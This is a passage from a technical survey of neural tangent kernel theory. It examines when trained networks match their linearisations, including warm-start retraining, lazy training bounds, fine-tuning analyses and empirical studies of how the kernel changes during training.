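- The step size is below $2/(\mu+\mu_{\max})$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

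The condition on the activation function excludes the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Most image classifiers use ReLUs, as do several of Lee and colleagues' experiments.

The proof starts from the fact that, within a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ of the random initial weights, the gradients change by at most $C\sqrt n$ times the change in the weights, for some constant $C$. While the weights stay in that region, the kernel's eigenvalues stay above $\mu/3$ and the residuals shrink exponentially. The weights therefore move at most $3CR_0/(\mu\sqrt n)$, where $R_0$ bounds the norm of the initial residual vector. This distance lies inside the region, so the weights never leave it. The kernel then changes by at most $6C^3R_0/(\mu\sqrt n)$ during training, and comparing the training equations of the network and its linear approximation gives a bound on their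 output gap proportional to $R_0^2/\sqrt n$.

The argument works only for widths above $(18C^3R_0/\mu^2)^2$. For 256 examples with residuals of about 1, $R_0$ is at least 16, so even with $C=1$ and $\mu=1$ the required width is about 83,000. If near-duplicate examples lower $\mu$ to 0.1, it is 10,000 times larger. Lee and colleagues nevertheless saw close agreement on 256 images at a width of 2,048. The theorem establishes how the gap falls with width, but the width it requires is far too conservative to determine whether a particular network is wide enough.

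### Why warm and cold starts agree at infinite width

Lee and colleagues' theorem covers only cold starts, but Mohamadi and colleagues need a result about warm starts. They consider a sequence of datasets, each containing the one before, and an infinitely wide network that trains to convergence on each in turn. They prove that the final function is the same as if the network had trained from its initial weights on the last dataset alone.

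Two datasets are enough to show why. Let $(X,Y)$ be the old data and $(X^+,Y^+)$ the enlarged data. At infinite width, one fixed kernel $\Theta$ governs both runs. Training on the old data gives

$$f_1(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),$$

and continuing on the enlarged data gives

$$f_2(x)=f_1(x)+\Theta(x,X^+)\,\Theta(X^+,X^+)^{-1}\big(Y^+-f_1(X^+)\big).$$

Substituting the formula for $f_1$ into the one for $f_2$ and collecting terms leaves

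$$f_2(x)=f_{\text{cold}}(x)+A\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),$$

$$A=\Theta(x,X)-\Theta(x,X^+)\,\Theta(X^+,X^+)^{-1}\,\Theta(X^+,X),$$

where $f_{\text{cold}}$ is the result of training from $f_0$ on the enlarged data. $A$ is the matrix that cancels. Because the old examples are part of the enlarged dataset, $\Theta(X^+,X)$ consists of the first few columns of $\Theta(X^+,X^+)$. Let $E$ be the matrix that picks out those columns, an identity matrix on top of a block of zeros. Then $\Theta(X^+,X)=\Theta(X^+,X^+)E$ and $\Theta(x,X)=\Theta(x,X^+)E$, so

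$$A=\Theta(x,X^+)E-\Theta(x,X^+)\,\Theta(X^+,X^+)^{-1}\,\Theta(X^+,X^+)E=0.$$

Repeating the step covers any fixed number of datasets.

In the earlier worked example, training on the old example and then continuing on both gives the same test output as training on both from the start. All outputs start at zero, and the labels are 1 for the old example and 1.5 for the new one. Training on the old example raises both the new output and the test output to 0.5. The new residual is then 1, and continuing on both examples raises the test output by 0.667, to 1.167. Training on both from the start gives the old and new labels coefficients of $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac23$, so the test output is $\tfrac16\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot1.5=1.167$.

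The result also follows from the fact that, of all the weight displacements that fit every label, only the shortest is a combination of the enlarged dataset's gradients. Both routes fit every label and move the weights only along such combinations, so both produce that displacement. The first run therefore doesn't have to converge, as long as the last one does. The argument fails if the second run drops some of the old data, because the weights may already have moved in directions that the remaining gradients can't produce.

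It also fails if each run penalises distance from its own starting weights. For one example with kernel value 2, label 1, starting output 0 and a ridge of 0.1, the first run ends at an output of 0.952. A second run on the same example, with the penalty measured from the new weights, ends at 0.998, even though no data has been added.

The remaining step is to show that the kernel stays constant through several runs. Mohamadi and colleagues adapt a theorem of Jacot and colleagues that requires the total size of the residuals over training to stay bounded. They argue that it does because the residuals keep falling, but a quantity that falls like $1/t$ has an unbounded total. Exponential decay would be enough, and Lee and colleagues prove it, along with the stability of the kernel, for a run that starts from random weights.

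In the theorem, the cold start begins from the same random weights as the warm start. Lee and colleagues show that, at infinite width, the trained outputs at a new input $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution over random initial weights, with mean $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$ and generally a positive variance.

### Warm starts in ordinary networks

In finite networks warm and cold starts don't agree. Ash and Adams trained models on half of a dataset, continued on all of it, and compared them with models trained on all of it from random weights. These are their accuracies on held-out CIFAR-10 images, in percent:

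| Model | Optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Stochastic gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer fully connected network | Stochastic gradient descent | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Three-layer fully connected network | Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression | Stochastic gradient descent | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

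The gap was larger for ResNet-18 with Adam on CIFAR-100 (41.4% against 35.0%) and almost absent on SVHN (93.6% against 93.5%). The warm start did little harm to logistic regression, the only model in the table whose scores are linear in its weights. The gradients of those scores therefore can't change during training.

These results show that the networks were outside the regime the theorem describes. They don't contradict the theorem, which concerns infinite width. If the networks' kernels had stayed fixed and training had converged, warm and cold starts from the same initial draw would have given the same function, and the average accuracies would have matched. The runs also departed from the theorem by using small random batches and, in some cases, Adam. But logistic regression trained with the same optimisers lost little accuracy from warm starting, so the choice of optimiser is unlikely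 to be the main cause of the gap.

Several further findings point to changing gradients. Ash and Adams found that a first phase of only a few epochs on half the data was enough to lower the final accuracy. In a linearised network, the length of the first phase makes no difference. By searching over batch sizes and learning rates, they also found warm-started networks that did as well as fresh ones, but these took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Penalties on large weights narrowed the gap between warm-started and fresh networks but did not close it.

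Ash and Adams measured much larger gradients from the new half of the data than from the old half during the second phase, and suggest that this imbalance harms learning. The linearised network has the same imbalance, because its residuals on the old data start near zero, yet it still reaches the cold-start function. The imbalance can therefore matter only if the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters also change during training.

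Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little noise before each round of training. This closed most of the gap and still fitted the data faster than a fresh start. The shrunken weights are a new expansion point with different gradients, so a kernel computed at the trained weights describes only continued training without this step. In a network without batch normalisation, the outputs shrink too, so the old examples have residuals again.

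Later experiments reproduce the gap and show that it depends on the model and the training recipe. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trains networks for 100 epochs on half the data, then 100 on all of it. In most of the small models, penalising the size of the weights, or their distance from the initial weights, made warm-started networks more accurate than fresh ones. These penalties gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16 network. There, shrink-and-perturb and resetting the last layer sometimes beat the fresh start, and the paper's own method, which rescales the weights, did better still. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that continued training can match the accuracy of training from scratch in half the time if all the old data remains available and the optimisation process is adapted to continued training.

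*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the warm-starting problem as one of overwriting features learned in the first phase, and tests whether raising the effective learning rate helps. A linearised network cannot overwrite features, because its gradients are fixed. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varies the amount of feature learning directly and finds that the best amount is higher when the data don't change over time than when they shift from task to task. Retraining on more data from the same source is an example of the unchanging case, so the settings that give the best network are also the least favourable to linearisation.

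A broader literature calls the problem loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn from new data. *FIRE* (2026) lists shrink-and-perturb among the current remedies, along with penalties that hold the weights near their initial values. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests language models of 5, 12 and 27 million weights on a fixed mixture of eight languages. All of them eventually lose plasticity, but the larger models lose it later. This trend fits the width theorems, but model size isn't the same as width, and the experiment doesn't compare the models with their linearisations.

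Mohamadi and colleagues' published algorithm continues training from the current weights after each round of labelling, as their formula describes. If a team retrains from scratch each time, it is unclear how large the error is when only one example is added, because Ash and Adams added at least 1,000 at a time.

### Lazy training without width

Chizat and colleagues give a criterion for when a model stays close to its linearisation, and it doesn't mention width. Let $h$ be the model's output on the data as a function of its weights, $Dh$ its gradient, $D^2h$ its second derivative, and $\rho$ the length of the residual vector at the starting weights. To remove the residual, the weights have to move a distance of about $\rho/\|Dh\|$. Over that distance the gradient changes by about $\|D^2h\|\,\rho/\|Dh\|$. Dividing by the size of the gradient gives its relative change,

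$$\kappa=\rho\,\frac{\|D^2h\|}{\|Dh\|^2}.$$

Training is lazy when $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, and so divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$, provided that the residual stays the same size. The initial output must therefore be close to zero, or the scaling will enlarge both it and the residual.

Chizat and colleagues prove that if the initial output is exactly zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move by $O(1/\alpha)$ and the model's outputs differ from those of its linearisation by $O(1/\alpha)$. This holds for a wide class of smooth losses, including cross-entropy, but the hidden constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, they also prove a bound that holds for all training times, if the model has enough weights to fit any small change in its training outputs.

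For a two-layer network that sums $m$ units and multiplies the result by $\alpha(m)$, the average $\kappa$ is at most of order $m^{-1/2}+1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. With the usual $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms shrink as the network gets wider. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term stays constant, and infinitely wide networks can then learn features.

Retraining offers another way to make $\kappa$ small. A network that has fitted its old data has a residual only on the new examples, so $\rho$ can be small with no scaling and no great width. Chizat and colleagues' quantitative theorem for the squared loss, applied without scaling, bounds the output gap by

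$$m^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)}{\mathrm{Lip}(h)^2}\,\rho^2,$$

where $m$ is now the number of training steps, each of about the largest stable size. The constants $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)$ are Lipschitz constants, upper limits on how fast the output and its gradient change per unit of movement in the weights. Halving the residual divides the bound by four. This comes closer than any width theorem to justifying Mohamadi and colleagues' intuition that a local approximation suits local retraining.

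The factor $m^2$ weakens the bound, because the number of steps needed, $m$, is at least the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the worked example the eigenvalues were 3 and 1, so $m^2$ is at least 9. For the near-duplicate pair, with a kernel value of 1.99 between the two examples, the eigenvalues are 3.99 and 0.01, so $m^2$ is at least about 160,000 and the bound is useless unless the residual is tiny. The same problem appears directly in the distance the weights move, which for a single new example is $|r'|/\sqrt u$, with $r'$ and $u$ as in the update formula. This distance can be large for a near-duplicate even when $\kappa$ looks harmless.

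### A penalty that keeps the weights close

Another approach is to change the training so that the weights can't move far. In fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a new task, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the squared loss, where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights. They leave the factor $\tfrac12$ out of the squared loss, so their $\lambda$ corresponds to a ridge of $\lambda/2$. Write $\rho$ again for the length of the initial residual vector, $L_f$ for the Lipschitz constant of the outputs and $L_\nabla$ for that of their gradients, both within some radius of $\theta_0$. Their Theorem 2 limits the movement of the weights under gradient flow:

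$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2L_f\,\rho\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty the right-hand side becomes $2L_f\rho\,t$, which grows for ever. With one, it never exceeds $2L_f\rho/\lambda$. Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on the gap between the network and its linearisation on the training inputs:

$$\|f_t(X)-f_{\text{lin},t}(X)\|\le b\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad b=2L_f^2\,\rho\Big(\frac{4L_\nabla\rho}{\lambda}+1\Big).$$

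Theorem 4 shows that the weights stay within the radius $r$ where the constants hold if the penalty satisfies $\lambda\ge 2L_f\rho/r$. Theorem 3 then applies at every time, whereas with a smaller penalty it applies only up to a certain time.

The bound keeps growing with $t$ even after the weights stop moving because, in the appendix proof, the penalty appears in the network's training equation but not in the linear comparison model's. The two models therefore approach different endpoints. The "+1" in $b$ comes from this mismatch, not from nonlinearity.

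A one-weight model shows the problem. Let $f=\theta$, with a starting weight of 0, a label of 1 and $\lambda=2$. This model is linear, so $L_\nabla=0$ and it is identical to its linearisation. It settles at 0.5 with the penalty and at 1 without it. At $t=5$ the theorem's bound on the gap is 9, while the actual gap is 0.5, all of it due to the missing penalty.

Giving both models the same penalty removes the "+1". The same steps, with a Taylor expansion of the penalty term, then give a gap of at most

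$$\frac{10\,L_\nabla L_f^2\,\rho^2}{\lambda^2}$$

at every time, as long as the weights stay within the radius $r$. This is zero for a linear model and doesn't grow during training. It is also the more relevant comparison, since Rahimi Afzal and colleagues go on to use kernel regression with a ridge, which is the penalised linear model.

Both versions bound the gap only on the training inputs, which is a drawback for predicting the effect of retraining. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also state that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays close to its linearisation.

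### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that a fine-tuned transformer with a single numerical output equals its linearisation around the pretrained weights, up to an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width (Lemma 1). The result requires no penalty. It also doesn't need the assumption, made in earlier work on fine-tuning by Malladi and colleagues, that the pretrained network's gradient on the new task vanishes as the width grows.

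Their Theorem 1 bounds the mean squared distance between the fine-tuned network and the true target function. If the network is wide enough and gradient descent stops at a suitable time, then with high probability this distance is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, so quadrupling $N$ halves the bound. The stopping time depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel and on the noise in the labels.

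The theorem covers retraining from pretrained weights, but it assumes that pretraining started from Gaussian random weights. Gradients vary slowly near those random weights, and the proof shows that they also vary slowly near the pretrained weights. The pretrained network's kernel then converges to a limit that depends on the architecture but not on the training data. The theorem therefore applies only when the kernel carries no information from pretraining, whereas real pretrained models are useful because of the features they have learned.

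Sun and Raskutti also assume that the activation function is smooth and that the difference between the pretrained function and the target lies in the space of functions the kernel can represent. Their proof requires scaling the attention scores differently from standard transformers. Their fine-tuning uses only the new data and stops early, whereas the linearised retraining prediction describes training to convergence on the old and new data together.

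### A two-weight network that breaks the approximation

A small network that can be solved exactly shows what the bounds are guarding against. Let

$$f(x;a,b)=a^3x_1+b^3x_2,$$

which is what a network computes if it multiplies each input three times by the same weight. The current weights are $a=1$ and $b=0.5$. There are no old examples to preserve, and the new example has input $(1,1)$, where the output is $1.125$. The question is how training on it changes the output at $(0,1)$, which is $b^3=0.125$.

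The gradient is $(3a^2,3b^2)=(3,0.75)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(0,0.75)$ at $(0,1)$. The kernel value of the new example with itself is $9.5625$, and its kernel value with the test input is $0.5625$. For a residual $r'$, the linearised retraining prediction is therefore

$$0.125+\frac{0.5625}{9.5625}\,r'=0.125+0.0588\,r'.$$

Under gradient flow the real weights obey $da/dt=3a^2r$ and $db/dt=3b^2r$, up to the step size, where $r$ is the current residual. Dividing by $a^2$ and $b^2$ shows that $1/a$ and $1/b$ fall at the same rate. After they have both fallen by an amount $s$, the weights are

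$$a=\frac{1}{1-s},\qquad b=\frac{1}{2-s},$$

and training stops when $a^3+b^3$ equals the label. The table gives the result for three labels, with the criterion $\kappa$, which here is $0.627\,r'$.

| Label at (1,1) | $\kappa$ | Predicted output at (0,1) | Actual output at (0,1) | Predicted change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.225 | 0.06 | 0.1309 | 0.1307 | 1.03 |
| 2.125 | 0.63 | 0.184 | 0.171 | 1.27 |
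| 8.296 | 4.5 | 0.547 | 0.296 | 2.46 |

The prediction overstates the effect by 3% for the smallest label change and by a factor of about two and a half for the largest, where $s=0.5$. The larger weight grows faster than the smaller one, and the faster it grows, the greater its share of the gradient. At the start, $b$ accounts for 5.9% of the kernel value at $(1,1)$. By the end of the last run, with $a=2$ and $b=0.667$, it accounts for 1.2%, and the kernel value has risen from 9.6 to 146. In the linearised network, $b$ accounts for 5.9% of the correction throughout.

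In all three rows, both models output exactly the label at $(1,1)$ because both train until the residual is zero. Their agreement on the new example is therefore no evidence that the approximation works, and neither is their agreement on any old examples that both fit. A meaningful test compares their outputs on inputs outside the training set.

Scaling makes the prediction accurate for this network, as Chizat and colleagues' theorem implies. The scaled model outputs the starting value of $f$ plus 100 times the change in $f$ since the start. The starting outputs and the label of 8.296 stay the same, but the weights now need to produce only a hundredth of the change. The prediction at $(0,1)$ is still 0.547, and the actual output becomes 0.538. The network still has two weights, so the improvement doesn't come from width.

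### Constants, losses and step sizes

Applying any of these bounds to a particular network requires values for its constants, which researchers seldom measure. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues come closest. They sampled weights at increasing distances from a pretrained language model, estimated Lipschitz constants at each distance, and found that they hardly changed. But they measured how fast the output changes with the input, while their theorems depend on how fast it changes with the weights. They also give no estimate of $L_\nabla$, the constant that measures nonlinearity.

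Most of the bounds also assume the squared loss and gradient flow, or steps small enough to behave like it, whereas Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' experiments use cross-entropy and AdamW, a variant of Adam. They argue that cross-entropy behaves like the squared loss when the two sets of outputs are close to each other. They also argue that standard results relate noisy training to its noiseless version, but those results usually need a strongly convex loss.

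A large bound does not show that the approximation fails, either. Chizat and colleagues point out that training can be lazy even when $\kappa$ is large, and Lee and colleagues' experiments agree with the linearisation at widths far below what their proof requires. Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning theory should aim for accurate predictions of typical behaviour, checked by experiment, rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. A practitioner can begin such a check before retraining by computing an approximate $\kappa$ for each new example. The kernel calculation already includes the residual and the gradient norm, and automatic differentiation can estimate the second derivative. Checking both $\kappa$ and the distance $|r'|/\sqrt u$ would flag the last row of the table above, although neither number gives the size of the error.

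## Experiments that expand around random initial weights

The width theorems don't determine whether a particular network is wide enough. The direct test is to train the network and its linearisation from the same random weights on the same batches, then compare their outputs or test accuracy. Some studies use kernel regression with the empirical NTK in place of the linearised network, since the two give the same function at convergence.

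This design tests whether one fixed kernel, computed before training, can describe a whole training run. A large gap between the linear model and the network is evidence against using the approximation to predict training from random weights, but a short retraining from trained weights could still be nearly linear.

### Close agreement on small datasets

In 2019, Lee and colleagues supported their theorem with several comparisons of this kind. In one, they trained a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 to tell horses from planes on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using the squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. The closed-form solution followed the network's outputs on individual images and the paths of individual weights throughout the run. A convolutional network with 512 channels per layer, trained on 128 images, agreed with its linearisation about as well.

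The empirical NTK gave more accurate predictions than the infinite-width NTK. The empirical kernel's change during training shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the width, whereas its initial distance from the infinite-width kernel shrank only in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. Lee and colleagues also trained 100 networks of width 8,192, each from different random weights, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the infinite-width formulas, so for very wide networks and very little data the average over cold starts is predictable too.

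The gap between the network and its linearisation grew as the number of training examples increased from 32 to 4,096. Under cross-entropy, the logits keep growing late in training, and the gap became much larger if the two models had already separated by then.

Their most realistic test used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and they again reported strong agreement. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) noticed from the published curves that the network appears to have reached just under 80% accuracy on its training images, and that a gap in test accuracy opened towards the end. The run probably stopped before the network had fitted the hardest examples, which tend to require the largest weight changes.

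### Standard convolutional networks

Samarin and colleagues ran the comparison on two image classifiers at their usual widths, LeNet with about 60,000 weights and AlexNet with about 60 million. They trained both with the squared loss for 100 epochs, one run per setting. The ImageNet subset in the table has 13,000 training photographs of ten kinds of snake. A multiplier such as ×60 means that every layer is 60 times wider, and the accuracies are percentages on test images.

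| Network | Data | Network's accuracy | Linearisation's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet ×60 | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet ×60 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet subset | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet ×4 | ImageNet subset | 57.0 | 39.2 |

At standard width, the linearised LeNet did about as well on MNIST as logistic regression on the raw pixels. The outputs of the original and linearised LeNets on single validation images diverged almost immediately, but stayed closer together in wider versions. Increasing the width helped in every comparison, but on CIFAR-10 a sixtyfold increase still left a gap of 13 points.

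Part of the gap comes from the linearised networks failing to fit their training data. The linearised LeNet reached only 42.9% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images it trained on. It had 60,000 weights to fit 500,000 outputs, ten for each of 50,000 images, so the kernel matrix was singular and the formula for training to convergence had no solution without a ridge. The wider versions had enough weights, but Samarin and colleagues found that their kernel matrices also had an effective rank far below the number of rows.

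Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) met the same obstacle in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, with a convolutional network that has eight layers of 512 channels and averages its last layer over all image positions. After more than 10 million steps, its linearisation had below 90% accuracy on the training images and about 70% on test images, worse than both the network and the infinite-width kernel. They trace this to the averaging, which widens the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. In single precision, the smallest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernels of such networks also fall below the rounding error at around 10,000 examples. Inverting a kernel matrix for this type of network therefore requires double precision or a ridge.

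In the same 2020 experiments, infinite-width kernels beat ordinary fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. This is probably because a single network's predictions depend partly on its random initial weights, whereas the kernel gives the average over all such weights. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks closed the gap. A difference in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the theory linking the two models has failed. Large learning rates and weight decay did break the correspondence between networks and kernels, even when the networks were wide.

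### Ranking tasks without matching accuracy

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, kept the images fixed and changed the labels. They compared a fully connected network, LeNet and ResNet-18 with their linearisations on a series of two-class tasks, and measured how well each task suited the initial kernel by its alignment,

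$$\alpha(y)=y^\top K\,y ,$$

up to a constant, where $y$ lists the labels as $+1$ and $-1$. The matrix from the earlier worked example, with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, has alignment 6 with the labels $(1,1)$ and 2 with the labels $(1,-1)$. Starting from zero outputs, the linearised network has to move its weights a distance of 0.82 to fit the first pair and 1.41 to fit the second. High alignment means a short journey.

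In one series of tasks, they labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of successive eigenvectors of the initial empirical NTK, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Validation accuracy fell along the series for both the networks and the linearisations, and ResNet-18 took longer to train and moved its weights further on the later tasks. The kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but it predicted the networks' accuracy poorly, and the linearisations were much more accurate than the networks. In another series, where a hyperplane in input space separated the two classes, the ranking was again correct but the networks were more accurate.

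On a task that separated CIFAR-10's first five classes from its last five, some networks did much better than their linearisations, but mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, the weights stayed closer to their initial values. This fits what Lee and colleagues saw in 2019, when the error of the linear approximation grew with dataset size.

A method used only for ranking can tolerate errors that would ruin a numerical prediction, which is encouraging for look-ahead acquisition. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked whole tasks, and their experiments don't address ranking single examples by their effect on a trained network.

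### How the kernel moves during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical NTK of ResNet-20 through 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices at two moments by

$$S(K,K')=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KK')}{\|K\|_F\,\|K'\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves the distance at zero, which suits the prediction formula, because without a ridge the formula doesn't depend on the kernel's scale either.

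A small distance can still come with a substantial change in the prediction. In the worked example, raising the kernel value between the old and new examples from 1 to 1.5 gives a distance of only 0.016, but the predicted change at the test input goes from 0.667 to 0.857. This happens because the smaller eigenvalue halves, and inverting the kernel matrix magnifies that difference.

Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changed very quickly for the first two or three epochs, then at a slow, roughly constant speed that never reached zero. A run with a constant learning rate gave the same pattern, so the scheduled drops in learning rate don't explain it. Those first few epochs also determined which region of weight space the network ended in. The researchers copied a network at different points in training and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made at the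 very start ended in separate regions, with high error on the straight line between them. Copies made after two to three epochs ended in the same region, and the later the copies were made, the more often their predictions agreed.

Fort and colleagues then replaced the network with its linearisation at various epochs and finished training with that. Switching after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of what linearising at random weights gave. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched the accuracy of the full 200-epoch run. The set-up makes these results look better in two ways. The linearised network starts from the outputs the real one has already reached, so a later switch leaves less to predict. Fort and colleagues also used test error to choose when to stop training the linearised network.

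In a third comparison, which is closer to retraining, they also continued training the real network after the switch, at a very low learning rate. When the switch came in the first few epochs, the real network still did better than the linearisation, so small steps alone don't make early training linear. With later switches, the two did about equally well. A warm start at a low learning rate thus looks close to linear from quite early in training, but the comparison used only data the network already had and measured only overall test error.

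Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the kernel's alignment with the target function, which gives the labels, grew far more during training than its alignment with other functions, whose relative order barely changed. This lets the network fit its training data much faster than the initial linearisation can, but it doesn't always improve accuracy on new data. When ResNet-18 was trained on one of the harder eigenvector tasks, a linear model built on the final kernel learned quickly but reached a much lower test accuracy than one built on the initial kernel.

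### Learning rates at the edge of stability

Later work linked part of this movement to the step size. A linearised network diverges when the learning rate $\eta$ times the kernel's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2, but real networks often reach this limit and keep training. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, called the sharpness, rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Under the squared loss, the sharpness is almost the same as the kernel's largest eigenvalue, up to a constant, so the kernel must be changing to keep training stable.

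Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer fully connected network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, at several learning rates and to about the same final loss. The larger the learning rate, the better the final kernel aligned with the labels. In one run examined closely, the alignment score (at most 1) rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step while the sharpness was falling, and changed by between $-0.0014$ and $+0.0003$ per step while the sharpness was rising. A small vision transformer behaved the same way.

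Their two-layer linear network suggests why. After a short initial phase its outputs on the training set are $c\,v$, for a number $c$ and a vector $v$, and its kernel is $c^2M+vv^\top$, where $M$ holds the inner products between the inputs. Once the network fits its labels $y$, $v$ equals $y/c$ and the kernel is

$$K=c^2M+\frac{yy^\top}{c^2}.$$

If the largest eigenvalue comes from the first term, a drop in $c$ lowers the sharpness and gives the labels more weight in the kernel.

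The closed-form prediction does not depend on the learning rate, so the linearised network predicts the same outputs for two runs that fit the same labels at different learning rates. The real runs, however, end with different kernels and, in general, different outputs on new inputs.

### More data

Comparing two models' accuracy at a single dataset size is unreliable, because the order can change with more data or other settings. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast error falls as the training set grows. If the test error is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ examples, halving it takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data. They used a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to separate dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of realistic synthetic images. The last column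 is calculated from their exponents.

| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at random weights | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Empirical NTK after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Empirical NTK after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 1,270 times |

The network kept its lead at widths from 16 to 1,024, at learning rates three times higher and ten times lower, with full-batch training and without momentum. All the runs used learning rates at which the kernel models can also converge, so instability can't be the main cause of the lead. When Vyas and colleagues kept the training set fixed and widened the network much further, its accuracy on these tasks first improved and then fell towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

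The last two rows look worse than they are, because a kernel taken after training on many images does well with only a few hundred examples and so has less to gain from more. A kernel taken after training on $n$ images, then fitted to those same $n$ images, matched the network's own accuracy. Freezing the kernel failed because the trained kernel kept improving as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to about a million, and a kernel from the old data misses that improvement. Linearisation is therefore poorly suited to retraining that multiplies the size of the dataset. Adding one example to several thousand should change the kernel far less, although Vyas and colleagues measured average error, not the response to single examples.

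They also disputed the two-phase account of kernel movement. They extracted the kernel at many points in the first 32 epochs, fitted each one to the full training set and plotted its test error against training time, with both axes logarithmic. For about half an epoch the kernel barely changed, and the network behaved like its linearisation. After that, the error fell along a nearly straight line, with no slowdown. Their data are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, because a quantity that improves by the same fraction with each doubling of training time appears to improve quickly and then slowly when plotted against epochs on a linear axis. But the kernel keeps improving after the first few epochs, and a kernel from a half-trained network is not a substitute for one from the fully trained network.

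### Adding layers

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested whether a change in architecture affects networks and kernels alike. They trained fully connected networks of width 10,000, with one and two hidden layers, on 1,000 simulated data points with 15 input features, and repeated this 50 times. Adding the second hidden layer reduced the network's root-mean-square error by 7.35%, from 0.207 to 0.192. For three versions of the matching NTK, the error changed by $-0.098\%$, $+0.013\%$ and $+3.43\%$. They conclude that the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

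The experiment supports less than that. Liu and colleagues drew the simulated labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance is one of the NTKs they tested, so kernel regression had the best possible model of the data and reached an error of 0.063. They used the infinite-width kernels, not the empirical NTK of the networks they trained. A single network also has random variation that the kernel averages out, and a few thousand epochs at a small learning rate may not fit the directions with tiny eigenvalues, which the formula fits exactly. The result is a fair reason not to choose an architecture by its infinite-width kernel, but it has little bearing on a prediction computed from a particular network's own gradients.

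St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, question the usual description of hidden layers in very wide networks as staying still. In their ReLU networks, each hidden unit moved less as the width grew, but the combined movement of the last hidden layer did not vanish. For example, if 10,000 units each move by 0.01, the layer's activation vector moves a distance of 1. The length of that vector grows with the square root of the width, so the relative change still shrinks, and the finding is compatible with a nearly constant kernel.

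### Many small expansions

If one expansion fails because the gradients change along the way, an obvious repair is to expand again at every step. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, call the result the telescoping model:

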